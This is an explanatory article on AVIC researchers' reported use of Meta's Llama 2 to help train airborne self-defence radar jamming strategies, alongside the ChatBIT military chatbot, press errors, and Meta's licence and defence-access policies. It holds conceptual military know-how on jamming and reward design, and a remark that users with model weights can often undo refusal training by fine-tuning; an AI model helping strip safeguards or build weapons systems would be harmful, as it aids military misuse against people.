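# AVIC researchers' use of Meta's Llama 2 for airborne electronic warfare

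## The paper and how it became known

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers with ties to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had built a military chatbot on Llama, a family of language models that the American company Meta offers for download. The article, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), was mostly about that chatbot, ChatBIT. Pomfret and Pang also wrote, in one sentence, that two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) had described in a different paper using Llama 2 for "the training of airborne electronic warfare interference strategies". AVIC is the state-owned group that designs and builds most Chinese military aircraft.

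Reuters published only that sentence about the paper and did not give its title, authors, journal or results. Most other information in English comes from Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, and from retellings of an article in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. These accounts disagree in places.

### AVIC and its Chengdu institute

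AVIC builds fighters for China and for export. In December 2026, *China's New Lightweight Stealth Fighter Aimed At The Export Market* (Newdick, 2026) described a model of another fighter at the company's stand before the Zhuhai air show. The relevant part of AVIC is the Chengdu Aircraft Design and Research Institute in Sichuan, which designed the J-20, China's best-known stealth fighter. China Daily calls the institute an AVIC subsidiary and has quoted one of its deputy chief designers on how small the J-20 appears on radar. The institute also designed the newer J-36, according to MiGFlug's *The J-36's Designers Have a Warning About AI*.

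Pomfret and Pang note that the United States has designated AVIC a firm with ties to the PLA. They do not name the legal basis, but the most likely one is the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. AVIC supplies the PLA but is not a branch of it, which matters when determining whose use of Llama Meta has called unauthorised.

### Jamming, language models and open weights

Electronic warfare is the use of radio and radar signals to detect, deceive or disrupt an opponent, and the defence against this. In May 2026 the South China Morning Post described it as jamming, spoofing and intercepting signals. A radar sends out radio pulses and picks up the echoes. To avoid being tracked, an aircraft can transmit noise on the radar's frequency to drown out the real echo, or transmit imitation echoes that make false targets appear on the screen. This is called self-defence jamming when the aircraft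 is protecting itself rather than others. Much of the difficulty is in choosing the jamming signal, because a modern radar can change its frequency and pulse pattern from moment to moment, and a signal that worked a second ago may now be useless. The AVIC paper is about training a jamming strategy, which is a rule for making those choices.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Training results in a very long list of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of data. It changes those numbers or adds a few new ones, at a small fraction of the original cost.

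Meta's Llama models are open-weight, which means that Meta publishes their weights. Anyone with a copy of a model can run it on their own computers and alter it, and Meta has no technical means of watching or stopping them. Users of a closed model send every request to the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse it.

Llama is not open source by the usual definition, which the Open Source Initiative maintains, although journalists, analysts and Meta itself often call it that. The definition requires that people be free to use the software for any purpose. Meta's terms forbid several purposes, including military ones, so a military aircraft maker would break them by using Llama. Meta also does not publish the text on which it trained the models, so nobody outside the company can rebuild one from scratch.

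### Identifying the AVIC paper

The Reuters story did not give the paper's citation, but Cheung (2024) did the same day in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*. Cheung discusses work by AVIC experts on Llama 2 and self-defence jamming, and cites "Optimization of Air Combat Self-Defense Jamming Strategy Training Driven by Large Language Models" by Peng Haojie, Zhang Wengyu, Chen Ruihai and Zhang Qiyue, published in the *Journal of Detection & Control* in October 2024.

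This is almost certainly the paper that Reuters meant. The company, model and subject all match. The Chinese title is 大语言模型驱动的空战自卫干扰策略训练优化, in which 干扰 can mean either "jamming" or "interference". Reuters' odd phrase about training "interference strategies" therefore reads like another translation of the same words. Reuters also quotes Cheung, so the two publications probably drew on shared material. That supports the identification, but it also means that they should not count as independent discoveries.

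A separate line of coverage began with an article in the South China Morning Post, which three outlets retell: The Decoder in *Chinese researchers experiment with LLMs to control military drones*, EurAsian Times in *China's J-20 Mighty Dragon's Designer Unveils "ChatGPT Military"* and iHLS in *Electronic Warfare Drones Enhanced with AI Power*. The iHLS article also relies on another website, Interesting Engineering. All three describe a Chinese paper on language models and radar jamming.

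| Account | Who wrote the paper | Where and when it appeared | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomfret and Pang | Two AVIC researchers | No details | Llama 2 |
| Cheung | Four named authors; "experts from the AVIC" | *Journal of Detection & Control*, October 2024 | Llama 2 |
| The Decoder | Chengdu institute and Northwestern Polytechnical University | Same journal, 24 October | No name |
| EurAsian Times | Chengdu institute and Northwestern Polytechnical University | Same journal, "last month" | No name; likened to ChatGPT |
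| iHLS | AVIC and Northwestern Polytechnical University | Same journal, 24 October | No name; likened to ChatGPT |

This is probably the paper Cheung cites. Otherwise, AVIC researchers would have had to publish two papers on language models and radar jamming in the same specialist journal in the same month, which is possible but unlikely. However, the retellings mention drones, while the title mentions only air combat. They also describe a model that the researchers had trained on military literature and records, and none of them mentions Llama. A newspaper might well leave out the name of the base model, and the researchers could have trained Llama 2 further on such material. The match is strong but circumstantial. If it is wrong, the link between AVIC and Llama 2 still stands, because Reuters and Cheung both report it directly. But there would no longer be support for the role of the Chengdu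 institute and the university, or for the details of the system that only the retellings report.

The joint authorship may also explain why Reuters counts two researchers and Cheung lists four. Both counts would be right if two of the four work for AVIC and two for the university. This is a guess, because none of the five accounts gives each author's affiliation.

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an developed a key component that works with the language model, according to EurAsian Times. Its researchers also co-wrote *Decision-making and confrontation in close-range air combat based on reinforcement learning* with PLA Unit 93995. The Decoder places the jamming project in the testing phase as of late 2024, while EurAsian Times places it in the experimental phase. Neither reports any use on a real aircraft.

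### ChatBIT

ChatBIT, the main subject of the Reuters story, is a chatbot for military questions and is unrelated to jamming. Cheung's citation lists six authors for the ChatBIT paper: Zhang Huaping, Li Chunjin, Wei Shunping, Geng Guotong, Li Weiwei and Li Yugang. Pomfret and Pang say they come from three institutions, two of them under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, but then name four: two bodies within the academy, the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University. The total is three only if the academy counts as one institution. Reuters dates the paper to June 2024, while Cheung cites the March issue of the journal *National Defense Technology*.

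The team fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion parameters on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Reuters says they worked by "incorporating their own parameters", which probably refers to low-rank adaptation. Cheung, citing the ChatBIT paper, describes this method as training a small set of additional weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. The model was meant to gather and process intelligence and to give reliable answers for operational decisions. The authors mentioned strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making as future uses.

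The researchers tested ChatBIT against Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot that American academics had also built on Llama. According to Cheung, ChatBIT scored higher on BLEU and ROUGE, which count how many words and phrases a model's answer shares with a reference answer. Developers of translation and summarisation software use these scores because they are automatic and inexpensive to run. They are a weak test of military knowledge, because an answer can share most of its wording with the reference and still get the one important fact wrong. A model that has just trained on military dialogues will also tend to phrase things as military reference answers do. Cheung also relays two examples that the researchers chose for the paper. Asked about the United States Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described its work accurately and Vicuna did not. Asked about a pair of Chinese metrics for evaluating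 weapons, ChatBIT gave a detailed answer, while Vicuna's was superficial.

Reuters wrote that ChatBIT had beaten models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model when Vicuna came out. This overstates the result. The figure comes from Vicuna's developers, who had claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality, not GPT-4's, and had used GPT-4 as the judge. There is also no evidence that anyone in the PLA has used ChatBIT. The authors did not say whether it was in service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities.

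### Which Llama

Reuters' description of ChatBIT also contains a mistake about its underlying model. In the copy of the story on the South African site Daily Maverick, Pomfret and Pang write that the team used "Llama 2 13B" and that Meta released it in February 2023. Meta released the first Llama that month and Llama 2 in July. Others repeated the error, including GZERO Media in *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*.

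Reuters seems to have noticed this. In the version on Investing.com, marked as published at 10:38 p.m. on 31 October and updated at 1:06 a.m. on 1 November, Pomfret and Pang refer to "an earlier Llama 2 13B large language model (LLM) that Meta", and the clause breaks off there. The same broken clause appears in Ghanaian Times' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. It is what would remain if an editor had deleted only the words "released in February 2023". An undated partial copy of the Reuters text on the site TechWorldBD has "an earlier Llama 13B", without the "2". The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* likewise has "Llama-13B".

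Cheung describes ChatBIT's base as a 13-billion-parameter model "based on Llama 2", but every detail he then gives matches the first Llama. He refers to Meta's research paper of February 2023 and to a training corpus of one trillion tokens (the word fragments developers use to measure text), whereas Llama 2 was trained on two trillion. On balance, the evidence suggests that ChatBIT was built on the first Llama.

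Reuters and Cheung both name Llama 2 as the model in the AVIC paper, so there is no such conflict here. Cheung also reproduces a diagram from the AVIC researchers that shows how they trained and debugged it. The version matters in practice because Meta first offered Llama for research and non-commercial use, then released Llama 2 under new terms.

### Other Llama-based work

Cheung found two more Chinese research efforts involving Llama. Researchers at an institute of NORINCO, a state-owned arms maker under American sanctions, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in computer war games. Police researchers studied Llama-based models for summarising reports, classifying incidents and deciding which calls to answer first, with work under way in the city of Yueqing.

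Reuters returned to the subject in July 2026 with Baptista's (2026) *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, which reported on Chinese use of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters again drew on what Chinese researchers had published. According to The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*, Cheung had by then analysed more than 60 papers, and Reuters found about two dozen further cases with military links when it checked that literature.

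## How Llama 2 was used to train a jamming strategy, and what the test showed

The AVIC researchers combined Llama 2 with reinforcement learning, a way of training a program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in a simulation and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for the results. Over many rounds, it adjusts its behavior to increase its total reward, without being shown the right actions.

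### Reinforcement learning and the jamming task

In a typical jamming simulation, the agent controls the jammer on a simulated aircraft while an opposing radar tries to track it. At each step the agent observes information such as the radar signals arriving at the aircraft and the distance to the radar. It then chooses a type of jamming signal, changes the settings or stays silent. The designers might reward the agent when the radar loses the aircraft and penalize it when it transmits to no effect. No published summary lists the observations, actions or rewards that the AVIC researchers used.

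Designers usually give later rewards slightly less weight than earlier ones. If the rewards at successive steps are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the agent learns to raise the average value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is slightly below 1. The resulting jamming strategy is normally a neural network far smaller than an LLM.

Learning is slow when useful actions are rare. In an invented example, only one choice in fifty disturbs the radar at any moment, and the agent must choose well three times in a row before the radar loses the aircraft. An agent guessing at random would succeed about once in 125,000 attempts, and until then it would have no reward to learn from. Even after a success, it would not know which of its earlier choices had helped. Designers often speed up learning by adding small rewards and penalties for intermediate steps. But they must use judgement to choose them, and two teams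 working on the same problem may score the same behaviour quite differently.

Outside advice can also shorten the search. If an LLM with some general knowledge of radar ruled out most of the useless choices, so that one in five of those left worked, the guessing agent would succeed once in 125 attempts. The advice doesn't have to be right every time, because bad suggestions score badly in the simulation and the agent learns to ignore them.

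### What the language model did

In Cheung's account, Llama 2 handles strategy by picking the best settings for disrupting an enemy radar, and reinforcement-learning agents handle tactics by adjusting the jamming in real time as the opponent manoeuvres. This division makes sense because an LLM has broader knowledge than a small trained network, which is faster but can do only one task.

In the South China Morning Post's account, as relayed by The Decoder, the two components work in the opposite order. Reinforcement learning first analyses the sensor data. The system converts the result into vectors (lists of numbers) and then into ordinary language for the LLM. The LLM chooses an action, and the system translates it into commands for the equipment, such as one that makes a jammer create false targets on a radar screen. iHLS describes a "raw data processor" that works alongside the LLM. This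 may be the component that Northwestern Polytechnical University developed, although none of the retellings connects the two.

Cheung and The Decoder disagree mainly about which part of the system makes the moment-to-moment choices. Cheung says the agents do, and The Decoder says the LLM does.

The reported speed of up to ten decisions a second, which leaves a tenth of a second for each, is some reason to prefer Cheung's version. An LLM writes one token at a time, and the computer ordinarily has to read all of the model's weights from memory for each token. The smallest Llama 2 has 7 billion parameters, which take up about 14 gigabytes in the usual format. A data-centre chip that reads two terabytes a second could produce about fourteen tokens in a tenth of a second, enough for a short command, not counting the time needed to process the description of the situation. A computer with a tenth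 of that memory speed, which is closer to what a drone could carry, would produce about one token. Compressing the model would help, and Cheung mentions compression in his survey of Chinese work on Llama. He does not say which size of Llama 2 the AVIC researchers used or what they ran it on.

EurAsian Times also reports that the system changes its attack strategy ten times a second "using reinforcement learning algorithms". That rate fits Cheung's description well if the agents make those changes and the LLM intervenes less often.

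Another possibility is that Llama 2 has no role once training is over. The paper's title refers to optimising the training of a jamming strategy, and Pomfret and Pang also wrote that the researchers had used Llama 2 for training. Llama 2 could suggest settings while the agent trains in the simulator, and the finished agent could then fly without it. Cheung's two levels are compatible with this, because he does not say whether both would operate on a real aircraft.

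Llama 2 may have received some training too. Cheung cites the AVIC paper in a passage on direct preference optimisation, a fine-tuning method in which developers give a model pairs of better and worse answers and adjust it to favour the better ones. A simulator can easily supply such pairs by scoring two jamming plans. That the AVIC researchers used their simulator this way is a guess, but it would explain why their diagram shows the training and debugging of Llama 2 itself.

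None of the accounts quotes the paper's description of its method, which would settle how Llama 2 was used. On the available evidence, Llama 2 most likely helped to train the agent in the reported experiment, and the researchers may have hoped to put an LLM on an aircraft later. EurAsian Times, following the South China Morning Post, calls the project the first publicly disclosed case of LLMs integrated directly into weapons systems. That claim would be wrong if Llama 2 was used only on the ground before flight.

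### The reward score

Adding Llama 2 raised the reward score by about 25–31% in simulation, the only numerical result Cheung reports. He takes this to mean that the agent jammed successfully more often and wasted fewer actions.

The percentage alone doesn't show how much effective and wasted jamming occurred. In an invented example, an effective jam earns 10 points and a wasted one costs 1.

| Agent's behaviour | Effective jams | Wasted jams | Score | Change |
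|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 20 | 80 | – |
| Stops wasting actions | 10 | 0 | 100 | +25% |
| Succeeds more often | 12 | 20 | 100 | +25% |

An agent that stops wasting actions gets the same 25% gain as one that defeats the radar two more times. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If the designers gave another 20 points for finishing the exercise, either improvement would take the score from 100 to 120, a gain of 20%.

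Penalties like these are common in real work. In *基于DACM-PPO的机载末端红外复合干扰智能决策*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to protect an aircraft from heat-seeking missiles with flares and a laser. Their reward includes separate penalties for using too many countermeasures and for using them to no effect, to balance protection against the use of resources. This is reasonable because an aircraft carries a limited number of flares. Waste matters for a different reason in radar jamming, where an aircraft that transmits needlessly can give away its position. Less waste is therefore a real improvement, but a 25% higher reward does not mean that an aircraft is 25% safer. It would be more useful to know how often the radar lost the aircraft with and without Llama 2's help.

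Cheung does not say what the researchers compared their system with. The baseline was most likely the same agent without the LLM, since The Decoder reports that the system did better than reinforcement learning alone. If the researchers stopped both agents after the same amount of training, Llama 2 may only have helped its agent learn faster, and the other agent might have caught up with more training. It is also impossible to tell whether the gain required an LLM without testing an agent given simpler help, such as a list of rules written by a jamming specialist.

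The number of runs is also unclear. Cheung's phrase "One simulation run by the AVIC researchers" could mean a single run or a simulation that they ran more than once. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of chance, and two runs of the same program can end with quite different scores, so researchers normally repeat the training several times and report the spread. The range of 25–31% could be such a spread, or it could equally come from two scenarios or two versions of the system.

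Cheung mentions no hardware, and everything he describes took place in simulation. A simulated radar behaves the way its programmers think a real one does. An agent trained against it will exploit any mistakes they made and score highly for tactics that would fail against a real radar.

### Speed and human experts

The other results come from the three retellings of the South China Morning Post article. EurAsian Times compares the system's ten decisions a second with a human's one or two. According to all three, the system made better decisions than experienced people.

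Speed is the less impressive of these claims. Aircraft jammers have long picked their responses automatically from a stored library of known radars, because people are too slow to do it. Comparing the LLM with an existing automatic jammer would be more informative. EurAsian Times adds that the LLM creates many more false targets per minute than a person can, but a good radar may recognise and discard most of them.

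Better decisions than human experts would be a stronger result, but the retellings omit almost everything needed to judge it: how many experts took part, what they had to do, how long they had, how they were scored, how many trials there were, and whether the trials involved a physical jammer or radar. If the experts had to work at the machine's pace, the test mostly measured speed again. The retellings do mention unsolved problems with chips, miniaturisation and security, and iHLS adds the size of the model. One would expect these problems in a system that still runs on ordinary computers in a laboratory.

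### The Baidu story

The claims about human experts all come from one newspaper article about one Chinese paper, and an earlier article of the same kind was badly wrong. On 12 January 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that a PLA laboratory had linked an experimental military AI to commercial LLMs, including Ernie, from the Chinese technology company Baidu. Baidu's shares fell 11.5% on the next trading day, cutting its market value by about 36 billion Hong Kong dollars. *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, published in the Chinese affairs newsletter Pekingnology, compared the article with the Chinese paper it was based on and concluded that the military AI did not exist.

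The researchers had only proposed a design, which they called a preliminary idea. Their "experiments" were three prompts they typed in themselves. In two, they asked Ernie how American forces might attack Libya and how Libya might respond, using a scenario from 1986. In the third, they gave another company's model a map from the 1991 Gulf War. As Pekingnology points out, Ernie could have learned about the events of 1986 from its training data, so even a correct prediction would have proved little.

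The newspaper originally wrote that the laboratory had "forged a physical link" between its system and Ernie. It withdrew this claim, the most damaging error, and added a correction. But it did not accept the wider criticism, and the amended article still said that the laboratory had tested a military AI on Baidu's model.

In the Baidu story, the military AI turned sensor data into descriptive language and passed it to an LLM, but Pekingnology found no such system in the paper. Later that year the newspaper described almost the same process for the jammer. The similarity is another reason to give more weight to Cheung, who cites the AVIC paper directly. It does not make the newspaper's description of the jammer false, since putting a situation into words is an obvious way to connect sensors to an LLM. The AVIC researchers also ran a simulation and scored the results, which was not done for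 the Baidu paper.

Pekingnology returned to the subject in 2025 with *Some Troubled Science Reporting at South China Morning Post*, a review of nine science stories, which found that the newspaper had repeatedly presented early research as working equipment. In one case the newspaper wrote that researchers had installed an Nvidia computer module in a hypersonic aircraft, when they had used a graphics chip to speed up a mathematical model of an engine. A similar error could explain the drones in the retellings of the jamming story. Other outlets still rely on the newspaper for this subject. Desmarais (2026) drew on it in a Euronews account of AI in Chinese electronic warfare, and also reported experts' view that the extent of China's military AI remains unclear.

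Even accurate reporting would not fully solve the problem, because the researchers have reasons to make their work look good. Recorded Future (2025), an American threat-intelligence company, advised scepticism towards organisations that develop or sell generative AI for intelligence work, since they probably have an incentive to exaggerate its performance. The same caution seems sensible for an aircraft maker's jamming system.

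### A simulated contest with narrower claims

*Frequency Point Game Environment for UAVs via Expert Knowledge* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of LLMs and jamming, is easier to assess. It introduces UAV-FPG, a simulated contest in which one side's drones jam signals and the other side's drones try to resist the jamming. An LLM plans the opponent's flight paths, using feedback on earlier paths to propose new ones without further training.

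Yang and colleagues compared the LLM's paths with fixed ones and found that the LLM's often, but not always, earned the opponent more reward. Fixed paths are an easy baseline because an opponent following one never reacts. The researchers limit their claim to the simulator, where a more varied opponent is a harder test of the other side's resistance to jamming.

UAV-FPG also shows that an LLM can contribute to this kind of training without operating a jammer. That makes it more plausible that Llama 2 also had a supporting role in the AVIC work, although the two systems use the LLM for different things.

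### Invented radar data

In June 2026 Zhang Xianzhe, an engineer at the Chengdu institute, published a warning about LLMs. According to MiGFlug, which relays a South China Morning Post report of 19 August, Zhang wrote that LLMs are good at searching large amounts of data and analysing weapons, but that they invent facts about aircraft, such as speed, payload and combat radius, and get the scan ranges and frequency bands of radars wrong. *Галлюцинации ИИ добрались до военной авиации* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the same warning, adds missiles and entire military bases to the list. MiGFlug prints some of this as direct quotation from Zhang, but the wording has passed through a translation and a newspaper, so it may be paraphrase.

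Zhang's subject was intelligence analysis, and neither account mentions the jamming paper. A case of the danger Zhang describes has already been reported. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, relays a CNN report that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship after a chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Feng writes for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the story, but the reporting is CNN's.

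The warning is relevant to jamming because frequency bands are among the most important things for a jammer to get right. If Llama 2 suggested settings based on incorrect information about a radar, the agent would try them in the simulator, score badly and learn to avoid them. That protection works only if the simulated radar is accurate. If engineers had built it from an LLM's incorrect description of a foreign radar, the agent would learn to defeat a radar that does not exist, and its reward would rise just as if the description were correct.

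## Meta's licence and its response

The AVIC researchers almost certainly broke Meta's terms by using Llama 2 in their jamming research. The terms prohibited military use, but they are a contract, which is hard to enforce against a Chinese arms maker that already has the model files.

### The terms

People accept Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* by clicking "I Accept" or by using any part of the model. An authorised employee can accept it for an employer. Users get a free, worldwide right to copy, alter and share Llama 2. In return, they must obey trade laws and Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which lists forbidden uses.

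Under the policy, users promise not to engage in, or help to plan or develop, activities "that present a risk of death or bodily harm". The first examples are "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The same line covers anything subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on exporting military equipment and know-how.

The policy names military use as an example of a dangerous activity and covers planning and development as well, so AVIC would have a weak case if it argued that a simulated jammer meant to protect an aircraft puts nobody at risk. The ban on military use is enough to prohibit the work even if the policy's arms-export wording does not apply. That wording is less certain to apply because export rules mostly concern American equipment and knowledge, and a jammer designed in China may contain neither.

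Meta released the first Llama under different terms. The *LLaMA License Agreement* allowed only non-commercial research and barred "military purposes". It also barred anyone on an American or foreign list of restricted parties, which might have excluded AVIC whatever it did with the model, depending on which lists count. Llama 2's licence has no restricted-party clause and allows commercial use. Military use breaches both licences, but the older terms govern ChatBIT if, as seems likely, it uses the first Llama, while the AVIC paper falls under the Llama 2 terms.

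### What Meta could do about a breach

The simplest remedy is to end the licence. The first Llama's licence ended automatically on any breach. If a user breaches Llama 2's licence, Meta may end it, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. Nothing in the model files enforces this, so AVIC would have to delete its own copies, and Meta could not check whether it had. Meta would also have to find out about the breach. The policy includes an email address for reporting violations, but people working on secret projects are unlikely to report themselves.

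Meta can also refuse downloads. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, users must give Meta their contact details before downloading Llama 2. This might stop an applicant who admits to working for AVIC, but AVIC staff could name another employer or get the files from another user, since the licence allows people to share copies if they include the agreement. By May 2024 the Chinese platform OpenI had a copy of Meta's Llama 2 code repository, including the licence, though it may not have contained the model's weights. How AVIC got its copy is unknown.

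Meta had tried stricter control with the first Llama, offering it only to researchers it approved case by case, but the model leaked. About a week after the release, someone posted a download link on the internet forum 4chan, and it spread quickly, CyberScoop reported. Users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Such requests can remove public copies from websites whose owners cooperate, but they cannot remove a copy already downloaded to a computer in Chengdu.

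A lawsuit would face several obstacles. The licence gives the courts of California exclusive jurisdiction. Meta would have to show that whoever accepted the licence had the authority to bind AVIC, and AVIC might claim immunity as a state-owned company. If Meta won, it would still have to find AVIC property in the United States or persuade a Chinese court to act against one of the state's main arms makers. Damages would also be hard to calculate, since Meta gives the model away. There is no report that Meta sued anyone or ended any licence over either paper.

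The same licence is much easier to enforce against Meta's competitors. Fortune (2023) noted that any company with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a separate licence. Very few companies are that large, Meta knows which they are, and most have property that an American court can reach.

Developers can also support a policy by training the model to refuse forbidden requests. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that many do this, and that the risks Meta wanted to reduce in Llama 2 closely match Meta's policy. But the risks the paper quotes from Meta's technical report are criminal activity, hateful or harmful content, and unqualified advice. Military engineering is not among them, so Meta may never have trained Llama 2 to refuse questions about jamming. Even if it had, a user with the weights can often undo such training by fine-tuning.

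### Meta's replies

Meta first responded in the Reuters story, where it cited its acceptable use policy and said that it took measures to prevent misuse. Molly Montgomery, its director of public policy, told Pomfret and Pang by phone that any use of Meta's models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy".

This clearly applies to ChatBIT, but less clearly to the jamming paper, since AVIC is not part of the PLA. In Deccan Herald's broader version, Meta executives told Reuters that the Chinese government was not authorised to use Llama for military purposes. That might include a state-owned aircraft maker, but it is a paraphrase, and the words Reuters quoted are narrower.

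In the same story Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that ChatBIT's authors had achieved much with 100,000 dialogue records. She called this "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens that developers use to train most models. The comparison is misleading, because the trillions of tokens go into building a model from scratch, and Meta had already done that. The way ChatBIT's authors tested it does give good grounds for doubting their results.

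A Meta spokesperson then sent a statement to Gizmodo, which covered the Reuters findings in *Open Source Bites Back*. The spokesperson dismissed "the alleged role of a single, and outdated, version" of an American open model as irrelevant, and wrote that China was already investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in technology. Chinese companies, the spokesperson added, were releasing their own open models at least as fast as American companies.

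The spokesperson was probably referring only to ChatBIT, the main subject of the coverage. The article also mentioned the AVIC work, but "a single version" can't describe both projects if ChatBIT used the first Llama and AVIC used Llama 2. No published statement from Meta mentions AVIC or jamming.

The point about age would be a weak response to the AVIC paper. Llama 2 was fifteen months old when the paper appeared, and Meta had already released Llama 3. But if the gain in reward that Cheung reports was real, an outdated model produced it. Llama 2 did not have to be the best available, because the simulator could weed out many of its mistakes. Age matters more for a chatbot like ChatBIT, where the model's answers are the whole product.

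The trillion-dollar figure is also of little use, because a national total does not show how much work a free model saved one team of engineers. The remark about Chinese models is the strongest part of the statement, since the AVIC researchers could perhaps have used one instead, and it has held up well. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, wrote that without two American releases that October, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

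In a July 2024 essay quoted by Gizmodo, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that closing models would not keep them from China, because America's adversaries are good at espionage and a stolen model fits on a thumb drive. He said closing them would mainly hurt startups, universities and small businesses. If he was right that even closed models leak, a list of forbidden uses was unlikely to keep a published model out of Chinese military research.

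### Opening Llama to American defence work

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that American government agencies and their contractors could use Llama for defence and national security. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, named fourteen partner companies in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. They included the arms makers Lockheed Martin and Anduril, the data-analysis company Palantir, and technology firms such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle and IBM.

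Some of the uses were ordinary office work. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster, and Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyse data. Scale AI, which prepares data and models for other organisations, was fine-tuning Llama for more plainly military tasks, such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". This was similar to what the ChatBIT researchers hoped to do. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, made the same comparison and pointed out that the Chinese researchers simply lacked permission.

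A Meta spokesperson confirmed that similar bodies in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would also have access, according to NDTV's *Meta Opens Its AI Models To US Defence Agencies And Contractors* (2024). These countries and the United States form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. NDTV also reported that Meta would have no say in how the agencies and contractors used Llama. The spokesperson said the countries themselves were responsible for using it ethically and lawfully.

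Clegg's main reason was competition with China. He expected one open standard for AI to spread around the world, as the Linux operating system had, and argued that America and other democracies would be better off if that standard were American. He also wrote that Meta wanted to support the security of the United States and its allies. Meta had a business motive as well. NDTV explains that Zuckerberg's open-source strategy pays off only if Meta's technology is in use almost everywhere, and a government is a very large customer.

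Gizmodo's *Meta Wants You to Know It Really Loves America* suggested that the Reuters report might explain Meta's sudden turn to defence contractors. An AIhub commentary (2024) also noted the three-day gap between the report and the decision, and argued that the decision appeared to contravene Meta's own policy. That argument goes a little too far, since Meta wrote the rule and can grant exceptions to it. It is fair to say, though, that Meta had presented military use as dangerous in itself and now treated it as acceptable for some countries.

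Meyer doubted that the announcement was a reaction to Reuters, because Meta could hardly have assembled so many partnerships in a couple of days. Zuckerberg had also said on an earnings call on 30 October, before the story appeared, that he was trying to get the American public sector to adopt Llama. Still, Reuters had put questions to Meta before publishing, so the company knew a story was coming and could have moved up an announcement it had already prepared.

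Deccan Herald has the best evidence of a connection between the Reuters story and Meta's announcement. Two people with knowledge of Meta said that its executives had feared harsh regulation of open models, and the newspaper reports that the story heightened those fears. Meyer also thought the announcement was partly a response to the kind of political reaction the story provoked, including a congressman's call for export controls. It is therefore plausible that the story affected the announcement's timing or tone, but nobody has established that it caused the decision.

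### Meta's policy since 2024

Meta kept the ban on military use in its published terms. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, from 2025, has the same wording, and its Llama 3 policy still had it in August 2026. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta tells government agencies, their partners and others to send a detailed request for separate permission if the policy forbids what they want to do. An approved American contractor could therefore use Llama for the same task as AVIC, and only AVIC would be in breach.

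In September 2025 Meta extended access to Llama to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and NATO and European Union institutions. In *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, Joel Kaplan (2025), Meta's chief global affairs officer, also described a pilot project with the US Army to speed up routine repairs and a partnership with Anduril on wearable devices for soldiers. He wrote that Llama suits sensitive work because governments can download it, fine-tune it on secret data and run it in the field without sending anything to an outside company. The same features would be useful to an aircraft designer in Chengdu.

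Meta's newer Muse models have varying licence terms. In August 2026 it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face (2026). This standard open-source licence does not restrict the purposes for which the model is used, so military developers anywhere can use it without breaching the licence, though export controls and sanctions may still apply. On the same day, Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg wanted lower American barriers to open models so that they could compete better with Chinese ones.

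Meta has not released the weights of its most capable models. It offers Muse Wonder through its own servers (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026) and wants to keep it proprietary (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026). If Meta found a forbidden user, it could end their access to the model by closing the account.

Three days after Muse Wonder, Meta released the weights of a somewhat weaker model, Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes extra safety training for the open version and says that the model runs on two desktop computers, where Meta cannot see how it is used. The model's custom licence includes an acceptable use policy. Lambert does not say whether that policy bars military use, and after Muse Glimmer it would be unsafe to assume that Meta kept its old ban. Lambert expects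 many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

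## What the case shows about releasing model weights

The AVIC paper is a good reason to restrict open-weight models only if four things are true: Meta's release gave AVIC access to Llama 2, Llama 2 helped, no other model would have served nearly as well, and a restriction could have prevented the use without unacceptable drawbacks. Hardly anyone disputes the first. If Meta had kept Llama 2 on its own servers, AVIC could have got the weights only through a leak or theft.

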